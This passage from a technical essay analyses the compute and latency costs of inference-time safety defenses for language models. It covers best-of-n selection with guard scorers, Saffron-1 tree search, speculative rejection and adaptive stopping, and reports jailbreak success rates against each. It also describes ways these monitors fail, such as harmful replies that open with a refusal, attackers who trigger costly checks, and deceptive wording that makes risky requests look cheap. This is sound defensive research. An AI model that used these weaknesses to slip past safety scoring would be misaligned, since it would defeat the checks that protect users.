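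$$\max\left(\frac{\text{model size in bytes}}{\text{memory speed}},\ \frac{2N_b \times \text{replies in the batch}}{\text{operations per second}}\right)$$

An H100, a common data-center GPU, takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. The model does this for each token, so a 500-token reply takes at least 2.4 seconds. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when the batch holds about 300 replies. On a nearly idle server, 16 candidates therefore take about as long as one and add almost nothing to the operator's costs. On a busy server, the extra candidates take up places in the batch that other users' requests could have filled. The model also stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, which takes about 1 gigabyte of memory for 16 candidates from Llama 3 8B.

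Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, explain why a larger batch of replies can take longer. Some replies may have to wait for space on the server, and generating more replies at once can slow down every token. The batch also isn't finished until its longest reply is. If reply lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, the longest of 16 averages about 765 tokens, so the wait is about 50% longer than for a single reply of average length.

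Scoring can add anywhere from under a second to several minutes of delay. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, timed guard models on a single A100 GPU. Llama Guard 3 1B took about 0.05 seconds per text, while the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which writes out its reasoning before classifying the text, took about 13 seconds. At those speeds, scoring 16 candidates one after another would take under a second with Llama Guard and about three and a half minutes with the larger model.

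Chat services usually hide part of the wait by streaming, or showing the beginning of a reply while the model is still writing the rest. OpenAI's *streaming responses* guide warns that partial replies are harder to moderate. Moderation scores requested with a reply arrive only when it is complete, and OpenAI advises developers to review them before showing the reply to the user. Following that advice rules out streaming, even when the model writes only one reply.

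Best-of-n can't stream any text until it has selected a reply. In the example, the user waits about 3.7 seconds for the longest candidate to finish, plus the scoring time, and then gets the whole reply at once. With streaming, they could have started reading almost immediately. The delay may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it grows with the length of the reply.

### Hidden reasoning and agents

Many current models write a long chain of hidden reasoning before they answer. If each candidate in the example begins with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 16 candidates take about 2,700 trillion operations instead of 154 trillion, and need 22 gigabytes of memory instead of 1. The actual number of operations would be higher, because this estimate leaves out attention, which is no longer negligible at this length. If the scorer reads only the final replies, it accounts for less than 1% of the computation.

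The system can save computation by reasoning once and writing 16 final replies from the same reasoning. This takes about 314 trillion operations, only 1.8 times as many as a single reply with reasoning. But if the reasoning ends with a harmful plan, all 16 replies will probably follow it, just as candidates written from one poisoned web page can all be harmful.

Agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, multiply the computation again. A system that picks the best of 16 actions at each of 50 steps generates 800 candidate actions and waits for the slowest candidate 50 times. The scorer can also use more computation than the base model. Suppose the task history is 10,000 tokens long and each action is 500 tokens. The base model already has the history in memory, so generating 16 actions takes 128 trillion operations. A 1-billion-parameter scorer that reprocesses the history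 with every action needs 336 trillion, but only 16 trillion if it also keeps the history in memory.

The operator could instead run the whole task 16 times and keep the best run. That works for an agent that writes a program in an isolated test environment, but not for one that sends emails, because all 16 runs would send them.

### Searching over partial replies

In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues found that beam search and tree search did worse than best-of-n for safety, even though they can abandon a bad reply after a few words instead of generating all of it. As in the results described earlier, Llama Guard scored replies from Llama 3 8B, and the attack supplied the opening words of each reply.

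With a budget of about 90 trillion operations, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-n, about 70% against beam search, and about 80% against a tree search that can try out continuations before choosing one.

Most of the difference comes from the extra scoring. Best-of-n calls the scorer once per finished reply, while a search calls it for every candidate continuation. Writing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 billion operations. Scoring a 200-token text from scratch with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 400 billion, as many as writing 25 tokens. Even if the scorer caches its work on the earlier text and processes only the new token, comparing eight possible next tokens takes as many operations as writing one.

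When beam search considered four continuations of each partial reply instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation required rose from 122 trillion operations to 320 trillion. In tree search, looking two steps ahead lowered the rate from 90.6% to 87.5%. These rates are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so the tree-search improvement would be a single prompt.

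Qiu and colleagues also suggest that search loses an advantage when applied to safety. In mathematics, a system can check whether several attempts agree on the answer, but most safety questions have no single correct reply.

The proposed solution is a scorer that predicts, in one call, the safety score that would result from each possible next token. An ordinary scorer outputs only one score, for the text it reads. At each step, the system looks at the likely next tokens for each partial reply it is keeping and continues with the combinations that have the best predicted scores. If each partial reply has eight likely next tokens, scoring them takes one call per partial reply instead of eight.

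To train the scorer, the team had Llama Guard score the conversations in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues after every token, which produced 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict each score one token early. Most predictions were within 1 point of the real score, on a scale from about −10 to 10. The scorer isn't trained on tokens that never occur in those conversations, so the system forbids them. These include non-English tokens, so a service in other languages would need broader training data. The scorer also works only with base models that divide text into the same tokens.

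The system saves more computation by storing the shared beginnings of partial replies only once. The team gave best-of-n the same storage method in its cost comparison. With every defense set to use about as much computation as best-of-32, the attack success rates were:

| Defense | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
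| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The result on Ai2 Refusals took 59.7 trillion operations, according to the summary page for *Saffron-1*. On the smaller sample, the new method in *Saffron-1* needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce the attack success rate to around 40%, while best-of-n needed about 190 trillion.

Apart from the 32-token limit on replies, the main doubt about these results is whether the scorer, Llama Guard 3 1B, also judged which attacks succeeded. The paper names no separate judge of harm and mentions using no other safety model. If Llama Guard was the judge, some of the replies counted as safe may still be harmful.

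### Dropping weak candidates early

Speculative rejection saves work with far fewer scorer calls. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, start from the fact that short partial replies take little memory, so a GPU can begin many more replies than it could finish. Their system works as follows:

1. The base model starts as many replies as the GPU can hold.
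2. When memory is nearly full, the scorer rates the unfinished replies.
3. The system drops a fixed share of them, such as the lower half, and continues the rest.
4. It repeats this until the remaining replies are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

The scorers in the tests were general preference models. A single H100 could run best-of-120 in one batch. Best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,900 to 3,800 candidates, to match the scores that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred speculative rejection to best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, and best-of-3,840 to best-of-120 in 63%. Speculative rejection gained less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with alignment training, because its shorter replies left less time to drop candidates.

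The reported 16- to 32-fold saving therefore applies to systems that would otherwise draw thousands of candidates. With 16 candidates, the saving is smaller. If the system in the example drops half of them after 125 tokens and half of the rest after 250, the total falls from 154 trillion operations to about 90 trillion, a 41% reduction.

Early scoring works only if a reply's beginning indicates how the rest will turn out. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the prompt was a request for help stealing from a bank account. A reply that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that started to comply scored −1.88 and then −0.50. They also drew 1,000 replies to a prompt and scored them after 256 tokens. The best possible cutoff would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without losing the reply that scored highest at the end, but no one can know that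 cutoff in advance.

Harmful replies can start harmlessly, and HaloGuard reports some that opened with a refusal. If early scores contain no information about later harm, using them to drop 12 of 16 candidates is the same as dropping 12 at random. For a prompt where half of the candidates are harmful, a perfect scorer choosing among the remaining four would then leave a risk of 6.3%, the same as best-of-4, instead of the 0.0015% it would leave if it scored all 16 finished replies. The operator would use 90 trillion operations to get the protection that best-of-4 provides with 41 trillion.

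The outcome is even worse if early scores rank harmful replies as safer than harmless ones. The system could keep a reply that opens politely but later gives dangerous instructions, and drop a blunt but safe reply that a final check can't recover.

A better scorer for this purpose would predict the score of the finished reply, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The critic in InferenceGuard already does something similar, but Saffron-1's scorer was trained to predict how Llama Guard would rate the text one token later. Until an operator has tested a scorer on replies that turn harmful late, it is safer to drop candidates late and to abstain if none of the remaining ones passes the final check.

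### Drawing more candidates only when needed

A fixed n spends as much on a recipe as on a request for weapons. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, instead draw replies one at a time and stop when another is no longer worth its cost. Let $v$ be the score of a new reply and $c$ the cost of drawing it. If the system knows how scores are distributed, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

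$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ v - \tau)] = c$$

The left side is the average amount by which a new reply would beat the threshold. For scores expressed as percentiles between 0 and 1, it equals $(1-\tau)^2/2$, so a cost of 0.005 gives a threshold of 0.9. The system then draws 10 replies on average and returns one whose percentile averages 0.95, while plain best-of-n needs 19 candidates to reach the same average.

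A real system has to estimate the distribution from the scores it has seen so far, which reduces the savings. In tests with general preference scorers, Kalayci and colleagues matched the scores of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer replies. But drawing one reply at a time is slow, since 10 replies at 2.4 seconds each take 24 seconds.

Jacobson and colleagues compromise by allowing at most two batches. If the best reply so far is at percentile $u$, a second batch of $m$ replies improves it on average by

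$$\frac{m}{m+1} - u + \frac{u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

With 16 more replies, the expected gain is 0.051 if the best reply so far is at the 90th percentile, but only 0.0008 if it is at the 99th. The system draws the second batch only if the gain is worth the extra replies and the delay. It predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is slow.

The team tested this in simulations, again with general preference scorers. The two-batch rule matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer replies. Knowing each reply's exact percentile would have raised the saving to 25%, and drawing one reply at a time with that knowledge could save at most 48.75%. When the simulation also counted delay, the rule saved almost nothing if every batch took the same time regardless of size. It saved 28% if the time grew in proportion to batch size and delay was weighted heavily.

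A fixed standard is a better basis than a percentile for deciding when a safety system should stop sampling. Rho and Lee, for example, stop drawing batches at a boundary for acceptable replies. Percentiles only compare replies to the same prompt. A reply to a harmless question may be perfectly safe at the 20th percentile, so drawing more would waste compute, while a reply under a jailbreak may still be dangerous at the 99th.

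The design that needs the least computation draws one reply, checks it, and draws the other 15 only if the check flags that reply. If the 1-billion-parameter scorer is the checker and flags 2% of first replies, the average computation is about 15.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 times that of a single unscored reply instead of 13.7 times. A linear probe on the base model's activations, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, would reduce the computation for the check further. Most users would wait for only one reply and one check.

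This saving reduces safety because, when the check misses a harmful first reply, the system never draws the alternatives that might have scored better. It then depends on the check's error rate in the same way as a filter that returns the first passing reply. An attacker can also raise computing costs by triggering the check, since each flagged request costs about 12 times as much as an unflagged one.

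*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a broader approach that chooses both a method and a computing budget for each request. It gives delay the same importance as accuracy in interactive use. A safety version would have to recognize risky requests before the base model answers them, and deceptive wording could make a dangerous request appear to need little computation.

### When training becomes cheaper

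Training uses most of its compute once, while selection uses extra compute on every reply. If training takes $F$ units of compute and selection adds $\Delta$ units per reply, selection uses more compute in total after $F/\Delta$ replies.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) lists training times of 5.5 and 4.2 hours for two methods that make a model safer in long conversations. If the slower one runs on eight H100s, it uses 44 GPU-hours. At the rental price Erdil uses, $2 per GPU-hour, training would cost $88 in computing. Erdil also cites a 2024 market price of 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B. At that price, the 15 extra replies cost 0.15 cents. Scoring all 16 adds about 0.03 cents if the scorer costs an eighth as much per token, for a total of roughly 0.18 cents per request.

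These prices are from 2024 and 2025, not 2026. But the break-even point depends only on the ratio of training prices to serving prices, so it stays the same if both have fallen at the same rate. If serving prices have fallen faster, selection remains cheaper for longer.

| Total cost of training | Break-even, always 16 candidates | Break-even, 15 more only for the 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $88, computing only | 49,000 replies | 1.7 million replies |
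| $100,000, with data, staff and testing | 56 million replies | 1.9 billion replies |

The $100,000 figure is invented, but it is probably closer than $88 to the cost of a careful project. A service that sends a million replies a day would reach 56 million replies in eight weeks. A service that sends 1,000 a day would need about 150 years, so it should not train a model just to save on selection. Each retraining adds to the cost in the left-hand column, which favors selection for an operator whose rules change often.

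The base model's size affects the result less than reply length does, because training and writing replies both become more expensive roughly in proportion to model size. With 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per candidate, the extra cost of always drawing 16 candidates rises to about 3 cents per request at the same token price, and selection costs more than a $100,000 training project after about 3 million replies.
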